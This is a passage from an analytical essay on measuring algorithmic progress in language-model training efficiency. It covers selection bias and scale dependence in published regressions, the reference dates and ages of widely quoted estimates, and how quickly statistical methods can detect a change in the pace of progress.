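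Whitfill also ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. He set the true rate at 45% a year, simulated differences between developers, and generated 1,000 datasets for each degree of correlation between ε and ln D. The regression gave 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5. These rates are in natural-log units, so the yearly factors are about 1.6 for the true rate and 1.2 and 2.5 for the estimates. Whitfill had to guess how much developers differ, and he warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

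Nobody knows whether the correlation is positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best data engineering, which would make it positive. But a company that can lead the market with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one, which would make it negative. Gopher is an example of a positive correlation, because its largest version was far bigger than any Cerebras-GPT or Pythia model, but one example is weak evidence.

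### The claim of a ninefold overstatement

Whitfill looked at experiments that vary the amount of data while holding algorithms fixed, which rules out selection. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and a later reanalysis of them, gave a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. If the regression's β is nine times too small and its β_year is correct, it overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, and an estimated halving time of eight months should be six years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

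Whitfill presents the figure as a first pass and says that the two values of β could differ for many reasons other than selection. The ninefold correction also changes only β, whereas selection bias shifts both β and β_year. According to the formula above, if selection had reduced β from 0.37 to 0.04 and training data had grown by more than about 12% a year, the true rate would be negative. Data grew much faster than that, so selection cannot explain the whole gap.

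Ho and colleagues attribute the small β to the scale of the models in their dataset. Another likely reason is that they dropped the irreducible loss. Only part of a model's loss responds to more data, so an exponent fitted to the whole loss is smaller than one fitted to that part. The same effect shrinks β_year in about the same proportion, which leaves the ratio of the two nearly unchanged. A small β is therefore weak evidence that the estimated rate is wrong. Selection may well have distorted the estimate, but an error of a factor of two or three in either direction, as in the simulation, is more plausible than a factor of nine.

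### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The regression also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch from recurrent networks to transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, an analyst who measures progress against recurrent networks will find an extra tenfold gain, or about 1.4-fold a year, even though nobody improved the algorithms in that period.

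Ho and colleagues' method can make this error because model size and date rise together in their data, and their main formula has the same exponents for recurrent networks and transformers. If loss falls faster with scale for transformers, part of the difference can end up in the date term. A commenter doubted this because the data include models of many sizes at each date, so in principle the fit should show no progress if later transformers were no better than earlier ones of the same size.

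Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested scale dependence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute training needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | What it does | Compute saving |
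|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Sets the size of each parameter's update | 1.87× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Computes the output of units in the network | 1.17× |
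| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the step size during training | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying the savings from individual components overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the modern transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one, whereas multiplying their separate savings gave 3.43 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not fit it.

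These small gains could not add up to anything like 22,000-fold, so the team trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. An LSTM is the type of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. At about 10^15 FLOP the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss, and at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. For each design, the loss above an irreducible 1.9 fell as a power of compute C:

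L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

In a later version of the paper, the fitted α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they took as the 2025 compute frontier for notable models, and added published estimates for techniques they had not tested. The total gain over an LSTM was 21,400-fold. Measured in doublings, 91% of that gain came from the transformer and from Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data. The gain from 2012 to 2023 was 6,930-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold, about three times as large.

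The main objection is the length of the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below 10^23. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17, so their curve is extrapolated over more than six. The later version of the paper puts the 2023 gain at 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they only weakly support any particular yearly rate.

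If the advantage does grow, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress to estimate. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares two rates for 2017 to 2025 based on Gundlach and colleagues' results. With compute rising as it did historically, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months on average, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

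Estimates of progress depend as much on the reference design as on the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold, which implies no progress. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains from mixture-of-experts, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other, and both found that the gain grows with scale. Adding newer models to a regression does not resolve these problems, because newer models also tend to be larger.

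### Better data, borrowed compute and missing compute

Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain more easily than scale dependence. *pretraining progress is mostly data* measured the effect of data by training models on different combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The models used up to 10^19 FLOP, and the researchers scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

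The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, about half of Ho and colleagues' rate. Over six years that is 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold, so the gains overlapped, as they did in the ablations. The share due to data may be smaller in large models, because small models have little capacity and benefit most from carefully chosen text. Forethought cites a study that found filtering the data helps at low compute and stops helping at high compute.

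Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the measured gains to data but sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Examples include new forms of attention (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another), a new optimiser called Muon and successful reinforcement learning. A regression with a single date term would average over such a change.

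Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early transformer, with 3% of the training compute. Analysts normally count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like a thirtyfold algorithmic gain. Including BERT's compute would remove the saving unless developers distilled many models from it. Distillation also cannot take a developer beyond the capabilities of the best existing model, so it speeds up catch-up progress more than frontier progress. Ho is not sure how much of the measured rate it explains, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

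Post-training can make estimates of algorithmic progress too low or too high. An estimate limited to pre-training, like Ho and colleagues', misses the gains from post-training. Estimates based on benchmark scores include some of those gains, but often not the compute behind them. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training and an analyst counts only the pre-training compute, the model looks twice as efficient as it is.

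### What the published rates measure

Byrnes's essay divides progress in language models into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimisers | The transformer, plus probably less than 10× since 2018 |
| Longer contexts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but not quantified |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, faster code | Roughly 3× to 20× for a given setup, then a ceiling |
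| Data | Expert-written text, synthetic text, distillation | Important, but not quantified |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, long reasoning, images | Not measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes uses these categories to explain the three similar rates his essay compares. He thinks Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time mostly reflects the growing advantage of transformers at larger scales. He argues that the threefold yearly fall in the price of using models comes mainly from distilling ever better large models into small ones. He suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain counts some gains twice. If Anthropic buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use might fall from 60% to 40%, and its engineers might then restore it to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, on top of the extra chips, would count the same improvement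 twice. Another commenter's figures are consistent with this, since the share of chip capacity that large training runs used varied by less than a factor of two between 2019 and 2025.

Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert and says he wrote the essay quickly. One of his arguments looks weak. He says better training data hardly improves perplexity on a fixed text, so data cannot explain much of Ho and colleagues' rate, but in their GPT-3 example, better training text alone cut perplexity by about a third.

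As a rough check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a recent open project that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. Byrnes suggests that hardware prices might account for 6-fold, better learning algorithms for 5-fold, tuning for 2.5-fold and better data for 8-fold. On that guess, algorithms and data together account for only 40-fold, a halving time of about 16 months, so the cost of training can fall almost twice as fast as the compute it requires.

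### Experiments instead of regressions

Whitfill recommends experiments because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets, which removes selection bias. He also suggests looking for events that changed developers' compute without changing the quality of their algorithms. Such events would be hard to find. A chip shortage, for example, might also push developers to improve their algorithms.

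Experiments could also date progress better than regressions do. A researcher who measures a technique's gain can assign it to the month the technique was published instead of averaging it over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a large jump in 2017 with the transformer, a smaller one in 2022 with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, and otherwise modest changes.

Since May 2024, a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible has also recorded the date of each improvement. A commenter on Byrnes's essay analysed the records and found very uneven progress over time. However, the contest measures training time, so the improvements include faster code as well as savings in FLOP.

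Results from small experiments may not carry over to large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The gains that inventors report for their own techniques don't solve this problem, because Gundlach and colleagues found them significantly higher than both later comparisons and the gains they measured themselves.

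Incomplete coverage is the more serious limit. Gundlach and colleagues covered innovations up to mid-2023 and excluded newer ones such as Muon and reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen other untested techniques, all from papers by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which publish their methods. Many leading companies do not, and those that do may publish a technique well after first using it. The techniques that experiments miss could matter a great deal, because Mertens and colleagues credited company-specific methods with much of the progress below the frontier.

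## How far back an estimate refers

Every estimated rate of algorithmic progress describes some date in the past, and its age is the time between that date and its use. The 8.4-month halving time was nearly nine years old when Tadepalli used it in October 2026. About two-thirds of that age comes from averaging over a long window of data, and the rest is the time since the last models in the data came out. The ideas behind those models are older still, because a technique exists for some time before it appears in a released model.

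### The date in the middle of the window

A straight line fitted to evenly spread data measures the rate at the midpoint of the window. To see why, let g be the rate at the midpoint and suppose that the rate rises by a each year. If u is the number of years from the midpoint, efficiency follows this formula:

ln(efficiency) = constant + g × u + (a / 2) × u²

The last term has the same value at equal distances before and after the midpoint, so it doesn't tilt the fitted line, and the slope is g whatever the value of a.

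If the rate changes irregularly, the slope is a weighted average of the rates at every moment in the window. For a window of T years, the weight is highest in the middle and falls to zero at both ends:

weight = 6 × (T² / 4 − u²) / T³

The models in Ho and colleagues' study date from 2012 to 2023, and the midpoint of that period is the start of 2018, before the release of GPT-2. The years 2016 to 2019 have 48% of the weight in the estimated rate of progress, 2021 to 2023 have 16%, and 2023 alone has 2%. If progress in 2023 had been twice as fast as in every other year, the estimated rate would have been only 2% higher. The eight-month halving time therefore mostly describes the years around the transformer's introduction.

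The data are sparse before 2017, which moves the reference date later, but by less than one might expect. For unevenly spread models and a steadily drifting rate, the line measures the rate at this date:

reference date = average date + (average of u³) / (2 × average of u²)

Here u is each model's distance in years from the average date. Suppose a fifth of the models date from 2012 to 2016 and the rest from 2017 to 2023, spread evenly within each period. The average date is then April 2019, but the reference date is about the middle of 2018, because the few old models lie far from the average and strongly affect the slope. If only a tenth of the models were that old, the reference date would be the start of 2019. Ho and colleagues have put their data and code online, so anyone can repeat the calculation with the actual dates. The result would still be approximate, because their regression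 also adjusts for model size and the amount of training data, which gives extra influence to models whose size is unusual for their date.

### From a new idea to a data point

A technique enters the data only when a model that uses it comes out, and companies test techniques for some time before that. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has said that developers run experiments before a long pre-training run to make sure they have the right algorithm, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Such work takes up most of a company's development budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released.

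Published ideas also take time to appear in the data. The transformer was published in 2017, but the earliest decoder-only transformer (the type used in the GPT models) in Ho and colleagues' dataset is from 2018.

A constant delay between invention and release makes an estimate refer to an earlier period but doesn't change the estimated rate, because it shifts every data point by the same amount. A changing delay also distorts the rate. If the delay shrank from twelve months to six over a three-year window, models released in that window would contain three and a half years of new ideas, and the estimated rate would be about 17% too high.

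*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes only models with scores on at least four of its benchmarks, so a newly released model can't be included until those tests have been run. The newest benchmarks also give the least certain information. Few models do well on them at first, so according to the paper, its method probably overestimates their difficulty somewhat.

Training compute is the hardest item to get. When a developer doesn't report it, Epoch AI's staff count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data if they can, and otherwise work from the hardware, according to *Estimation*. For example, OpenAI's blog post on ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported about 2,500 days of work by a V100 chip. A V100 can do 125 × 10^12 operations a second in the number format that Epoch AI assumed. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the chips' peak speed,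 and Epoch AI assumed 30%. Its estimate was therefore 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI grades how certain each entry is. With 90% confidence, the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. It gives GPT-4's figure as an example of a speculative estimate, based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

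When even such reports are missing, the staff can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. For leading language models from 2024, they fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. These estimates can't be used to measure algorithmic progress because they assume how efficient the model is. If a company found a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, the method would still assign it the usual compute, and the data would not show the gain. Epoch AI therefore advises analysts to exclude these estimates from studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute, and labels them in its database so they can be filtered out.

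### What developers disclose

Companies now disclose less than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment of AI developers, gives an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The subjects companies are most secretive about include training compute, training data and what happens to their models after release. Part of the fall in the score may come from changes to the index, which added new criteria in 2025 and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, but some of it is real. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers questioned the company's commitments. AI21 Labs moved the other way, rising from second-to-last place in 2023 to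 first in 2025.

Epoch AI's database keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it contained more than 3,700 models in November 2026, some dating back to 1950. But Epoch AI notes that its counts of large models include only those that developers have announced and whose compute it can estimate.

The gap is widest for the models that matter most for a current estimate. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Perhaps no company trained a larger model in the following year, or perhaps outsiders could not estimate the compute of any larger models. Public estimates could still exist for closed frontier models from 2026 that used less compute than Grok 4.

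Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates compute by company, covering how much five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. An efficiency estimate needs the compute used to train a particular model, so a company's total cannot serve as a data point. Multiplying the total by a typical share for final training runs would give a rough figure, but the 10% figure is only for OpenAI in 2024.

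Analysts therefore rely heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose developers tend to publish more about training. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), these models have trailed closed ones by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026, with an average gap of eight points. The index has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months, so four months may be too low. If open-weight models are equally far behind in training efficiency, an estimate that depends on them is several months more out of date than their release dates suggest.

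### How short a window can be

A shorter window brings the reference date closer to the present but makes the estimate noisier. The best length depends on how fast the rate of progress is changing. Suppose the analyst wants the rate on the day of the last model in the data, and the true rate drifts by a per year. The line measures the rate T / 2 years earlier, so it is wrong by a × T / 2. It also has the random error of the slope, whose variance is 12 × s² / (r × T³) for r models a year that scatter by s around the line. The total squared error is:

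error² = (a × T / 2)² + 12 × s² / (r × T³)

The first term grows with T and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the window with the smallest total error:

T = (72 × s² / (r × a²))^(1/5)

With an s of 1, 20 models a year and a drift of 0.3 a year, T is (72 / 1.8)^(1/5), or about 2.1 years, so the reference date is about a year before the last model. The lag causes an error of about 0.31 and chance an error of about 0.26, and the root of the sum of their squares is about 0.41. If the true yearly gain were threefold, estimates would typically fall between twofold and 4.5-fold.

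| Drift in the rate per year | Best window | Reference date before the last model | Typical total error in the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | a factor of 1.2 |
| 0.15 | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | a factor of 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 years | 0.8 years | a factor of 1.8 |

A drift of 0.15 would raise the yearly gain from 2.8-fold at the start of 2018 to about 9.4-fold at the start of 2026, close to Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold. Some of that increase comes from counting post-training, so the true drift may be smaller. The formula requires a value for *a*, which nobody knows, and estimating it from the same data adds error.

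Because the best window depends on a fifth root, four times as many models a year would shorten it by only about a quarter. Poor disclosure of compute lengthens the window, which makes estimates older as well as less certain. An error in compute of a factor of 10 at 90% confidence, as in Epoch AI's "likely" grade, amounts to a typical error of 1.4 in natural-log units. Combining this with a scatter of 1 between developers raises s to about 1.7, and at a drift of 0.3 the best window grows from 2.1 to 2.6 years.

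By the same formula, a twelve-year window would be best for measuring the latest rate only if the rate drifted by no more than about 0.004 a year. Ho and colleagues chose their window to measure average progress since the beginning of deep learning, so their estimate is misleading when others quote it as today's rate.

An analyst could also fit a curve instead of a straight line, which would allow for the drift and remove the lag, but the standard error of the rate at the end of the window would be four times as large. For a five-year window it would rise from 0.07 to 0.28, which is still less than the total error of 0.41 from the best straight line at a drift of 0.3. However, the curve is reliable only if the rate drifts steadily. A sudden change, such as the introduction of reasoning models in late 2024, would distort the curve and misstate the rate.

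### The main studies by reference date

The reference dates in this table assume that the data are spread evenly over each study's window, so they could be wrong by half a year or more.

| Study | Data window | Published | Approximate reference date | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 2012–2019 | 2020 | Early 2016 | 1.7× | — |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (images) | About 2012–2022 | 2022 | About 2017 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× (95%; halving time of 3.55 to 25.40 months) |
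| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2024 | 2018 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90% in the NeurIPS abstract) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | 2025 | 2018 | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× (exponents varied by 25%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 2025 | Early 2022 | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues (shared progress) | October 2022 – March 2025 | 2026 | Early 2024 | 3.5× | — |
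| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 2023–2025 | 2025 | Mid-2024 | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Scher | March 2023 – September 2025 | 2025 | Late 2024 | 16× (median) | 9× to 30,000× (across capability levels) |

None of these studies includes a model from 2026, and the most recent reference date is about two years old.

The estimated gains tend to rise with the reference date. This could mean that progress has accelerated, but what the studies measure has also changed. The earliest two used images, Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, and most of the later ones include some gains from post-training. The last three have reference dates within a year of one another, but their central estimates range from 3.5 to 16. Differences in method can therefore produce a spread almost as large as the one between 2016 and 2024.

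Scher's estimate uses a separate line for each capability level, so it has no single reference date. The line for level 10 covers March 2023 to April 2024, with a midpoint in October 2023, while the line for level 45 has its midpoint in late May 2025. The average of the midpoints, using his weights for the levels, is November 2024.

The Rosetta Stone estimate combines data from different periods. The yearly rise in b, the part of capability that compute doesn't explain, comes from frontier models up to GPT-5. The slope k, the gain in capability from extra compute, comes from the LLaMA families, the newest of which is Llama 3.1, from July 2024. None of those LLaMA models is a reasoning model, but every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was. If reasoning training changed how much capability a given amount of compute adds, the estimate for 2025 divides a recent rise in b by an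 outdated k. Whitfill and colleagues face the same problem, since their slope comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024.

### Publication and continued use

Publishing takes little time compared with the other delays. Ho and colleagues' first version appeared about three months after their data window ended, and Scher published within three months of the last model in his data. The 8.4-month figure was nearly nine years old when Tadepalli used it, counting from the midpoint of its data window. About six of those years separated the midpoint from the end of the window, analysis and publication took less than three months, and 2.6 years came from continued use. A three-year window ending on the same date would have reduced the figure's age by more than four years.

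The longer people use an estimate, the older it gets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries could check one another's AI projects, applies the threefold yearly gain to 2022 to 2024. Works published in 2026 use figures of very different ages.

| Where the rate appears | Rate | Approximate reference date | Age at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
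| *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (March 2026) | 16-month doubling | Early 2016 | 10 years |
| Tadepalli (October 2026) | 8.4-month halving, one of four inputs | Early 2018 | Nearly 9 years |
| *The Closing Window* (August 2026), lower end | 3× a year | Early 2018 | 8.5 years |
| Bengio and colleagues (February 2026) | 2× to 6× a year | Early 2018 | 8 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) | 3× a year | Early 2018 | 7.5 years |
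| *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) | 6× a year | Mid-2024 | 2 years |
| *The Closing Window* (August 2026), upper end | 60× a year | Late 2024 | Under 2 years |

If the reference date of Ho and colleagues' estimate is mid-2018, the ages based on it are half a year shorter.

The two ends of the range in *The Closing Window* describe periods almost seven years apart. The range therefore mixes uncertainty about the rate at one time with possible change in the rate over time, and a reader cannot separate the two.

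Tadepalli's baseline is also older than it looks. Two of the four estimates behind it are the pre-training figure and the nine-month halving time for image recognition, which describes progress around 2017. According to the paper, none of the four measures exactly the quantity in its model, and the pre-training rate is much lower than other measures of efficiency progress. This gap would be expected if it came partly from the age of the pre-training figure.

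### The current rate and the current level

An estimate of the level of efficiency can refer to a much more recent date than an estimate of its rate of improvement. Measuring a rate requires several models spread over time, but one model with known training compute is enough to establish a level. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. This is an upper limit on the compute needed at the time, since another developer may have reached the same score with less and not disclosed it.

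Bringing an estimated level up to date requires a rate of progress for the time since the estimate, and the uncertainty in that rate compounds over that time. The 2-to-22-month interval from Ho and colleagues gives the following gains.

| Time carried forward | Halving time of 22 months | Halving time of 8 months | Halving time of 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5× | 2.8× | 64× |
| 2 years | 2.1× | 8× | 4,096× |
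| 3 years | 3.1× | 23× | 262,144× |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* calculates that if training a model took 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) in 2022, training the same model would take only about 1,000 in 2024, assuming a threefold efficiency gain each year. Halving times between 22 and 2 months would give answers from about 4,700 chips down to two or three. The low end is absurd, but the high end could be right, in which case an inspector who relied on the 1,000 figure would expect nearly five times too few chips.

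Even this range is too narrow, because the interval covers uncertainty about the average rate between 2012 and 2023 but not changes in the rate after that. If the rate was 2.8-fold a year at the start of 2018 and its natural logarithm rose by 0.15 a year, the gain over 2024 and 2025 would be about 65-fold, compared with eightfold at a constant rate.

Ho tries to close this gap by judgement, with a best guess of tenfold a year. Over two years, his 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold a year compounds to a gain of between 4- and 2,500-fold. This range is hardly narrower than the one from the 2024 study, but its centre is 100-fold instead of 8-fold. The choice of central rate therefore changes an estimate of 2026 efficiency that starts from 2024 by more than a factor of ten.

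Carrying an average rate forward also assumes that progress is smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that long periods of small refinements alternate with rare changes of design. For training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the size it uses for 2023, the move from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times more efficient, which is 72% of all the progress it measured, in logarithmic terms. If this account is right, the average rate overstates progress in most years and greatly understates it in a few, so a two-year forecast based on that rate will probably be too high or too low.

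The level of efficiency also depends on the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, according to the same paper, algorithmic progress over about a decade may amount to only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. A single figure for the "current level of efficiency" can therefore be up to date and right for a leading company but far too high for a small laboratory.

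## How soon a change of pace can be seen

An analyst who knows the average rate of progress over ten years may still be unable to tell whether progress sped up in the last two. The average is the slope of one line fitted to all the models in the data, while a change of pace is the difference between two slopes, each fitted to only some of the models.

Suppose the analyst plots the training compute of equally capable models against their release dates, splits the window in the middle and fits a line to each half. Each half has half as many models over half the time, so the standard error of its slope is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as large as for one line through all the data. Subtracting one slope from the other combines the two errors and adds a factor of √2:

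standard error of the change = 2^1.5 × √2 × standard error of a single slope = 4 × standard error of a single slope

If the two lines must meet in the middle, the standard error for a change in the rate is still four times that for the rate itself. With 20 models a year, and compute that typically differs from the trend by a factor of 2.7, a three-year window gives standard errors of 0.15 for the rate and 0.60 for a change in it, in natural-log units. If efficiency growth jumped from threefold to ninefold a year halfway through, the rate would rise by 1.1, which is less than two standard errors.

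A recent change is harder to see. Even if the analyst knew the old rate and the date of the change exactly, the standard error of the new slope after t years would be √3 × s / (√r × t^1.5), where s is the scatter and r is the number of models per year. The jump from threefold to ninefold would equal two standard errors after about nine months, and even then the estimated change would fall below that threshold half the time.

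### A split test on the language-model data

In the first version of their study, Ho and colleagues looked for a single change of pace between 2012 and 2023. They added a variable to their main formula that let the halving time differ between models published before and after a cutoff date. They tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. The halving time was shorter after all five cutoffs, but the difference was marked only for 2017.

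The transformer appeared in 2017, so the result could reflect a real change. But the data from before that year are sparse, which makes the earlier group's halving time unreliable. Trying five cutoffs also makes it more likely that a large difference will appear by chance. Ho and colleagues conclude that the test provides no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they call their approach "statistically under-powered", meaning that it could easily miss a real effect.

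By a rough calculation, a change in the middle of the window would have stood out clearly only if it had raised efficiency growth from 2.7-fold to more than 30-fold a year. The 95% interval for the main halving time in that version, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.32 in the yearly logarithmic growth rate. The standard error for a mid-window change in that rate is about four times as large, or 1.3, and a clear change would have to be about twice that.

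Ho and colleagues also use the test to argue that progress did not slow after the transformer, because the rate rose slightly after the 2018 cutoff. But a test this weak could miss a slowdown as easily as a speed-up.

### A test on simulated data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a more encouraging result from simulated data. In the simulation, the capability of new models rises steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and faster after that, while benchmarks get harder at a constant pace. One example has 600 models spread over ten years, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and counts only scores between 5% and 95%.

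The detection method uses only these scores. It estimates each model's capability, then fits a line with one bend to the most capable models at each date, placing the bend at the date that gives the best fit. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations were hardly quicker to detect. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The paper's main text and appendix list different settings for these experiments, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

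Two to three months is much shorter than the nine months calculated above, mainly because capability scores in the simulation are much less noisy than compute data. The paper's example of noise in the scores is 0.05 capability units, or one to two months of progress. The noise in compute data, a factor of 2.7, equals about eleven months of progress at a threefold yearly gain. Detecting a change in training efficiency itself would therefore take much longer.

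The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. One likely reason is that the date of the bend is itself fitted to the data, so the fit can place it wherever random variation looks most like a change of pace.

A short detection time is of little use if false alarms are common. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has recently doubled. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, it gives enough false alarms that an alarm would raise that chance only to 23%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm would raise it to 69%. The analyst could reduce false alarms by setting a higher ratio or waiting for more data, but would then detect real accelerations later. The paper calls its method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommends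 using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

### The break of 2024

On real benchmark scores, the same method placed a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 a year after it. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the paper's threshold of 2, so the method did not detect an acceleration. A slope about 2% higher after the break would have reached the threshold, and a routine revision of recent models' scores could change the slope by that much.

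The paper came out in late 2025, about a year and a half after the break. Its fit used all the data available by then, so it does not show whether the method would have found the break in the summer of 2024. The paper also includes a forecast made as if at the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. This date was deliberately chosen as the worst possible moment for a forecast, yet extending the existing trend only slightly underestimated capabilities over the next year. Someone who just compared forecasts with results would therefore have had little reason in the first few months to suspect a large change.

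Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reaches a similar result with data up to December 2025. It fitted a straight line and a bent line to the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since December 2021. The best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. The bent line fitted better even after a penalty for its two extra constants, and it did better on the stricter of two such criteria in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets.

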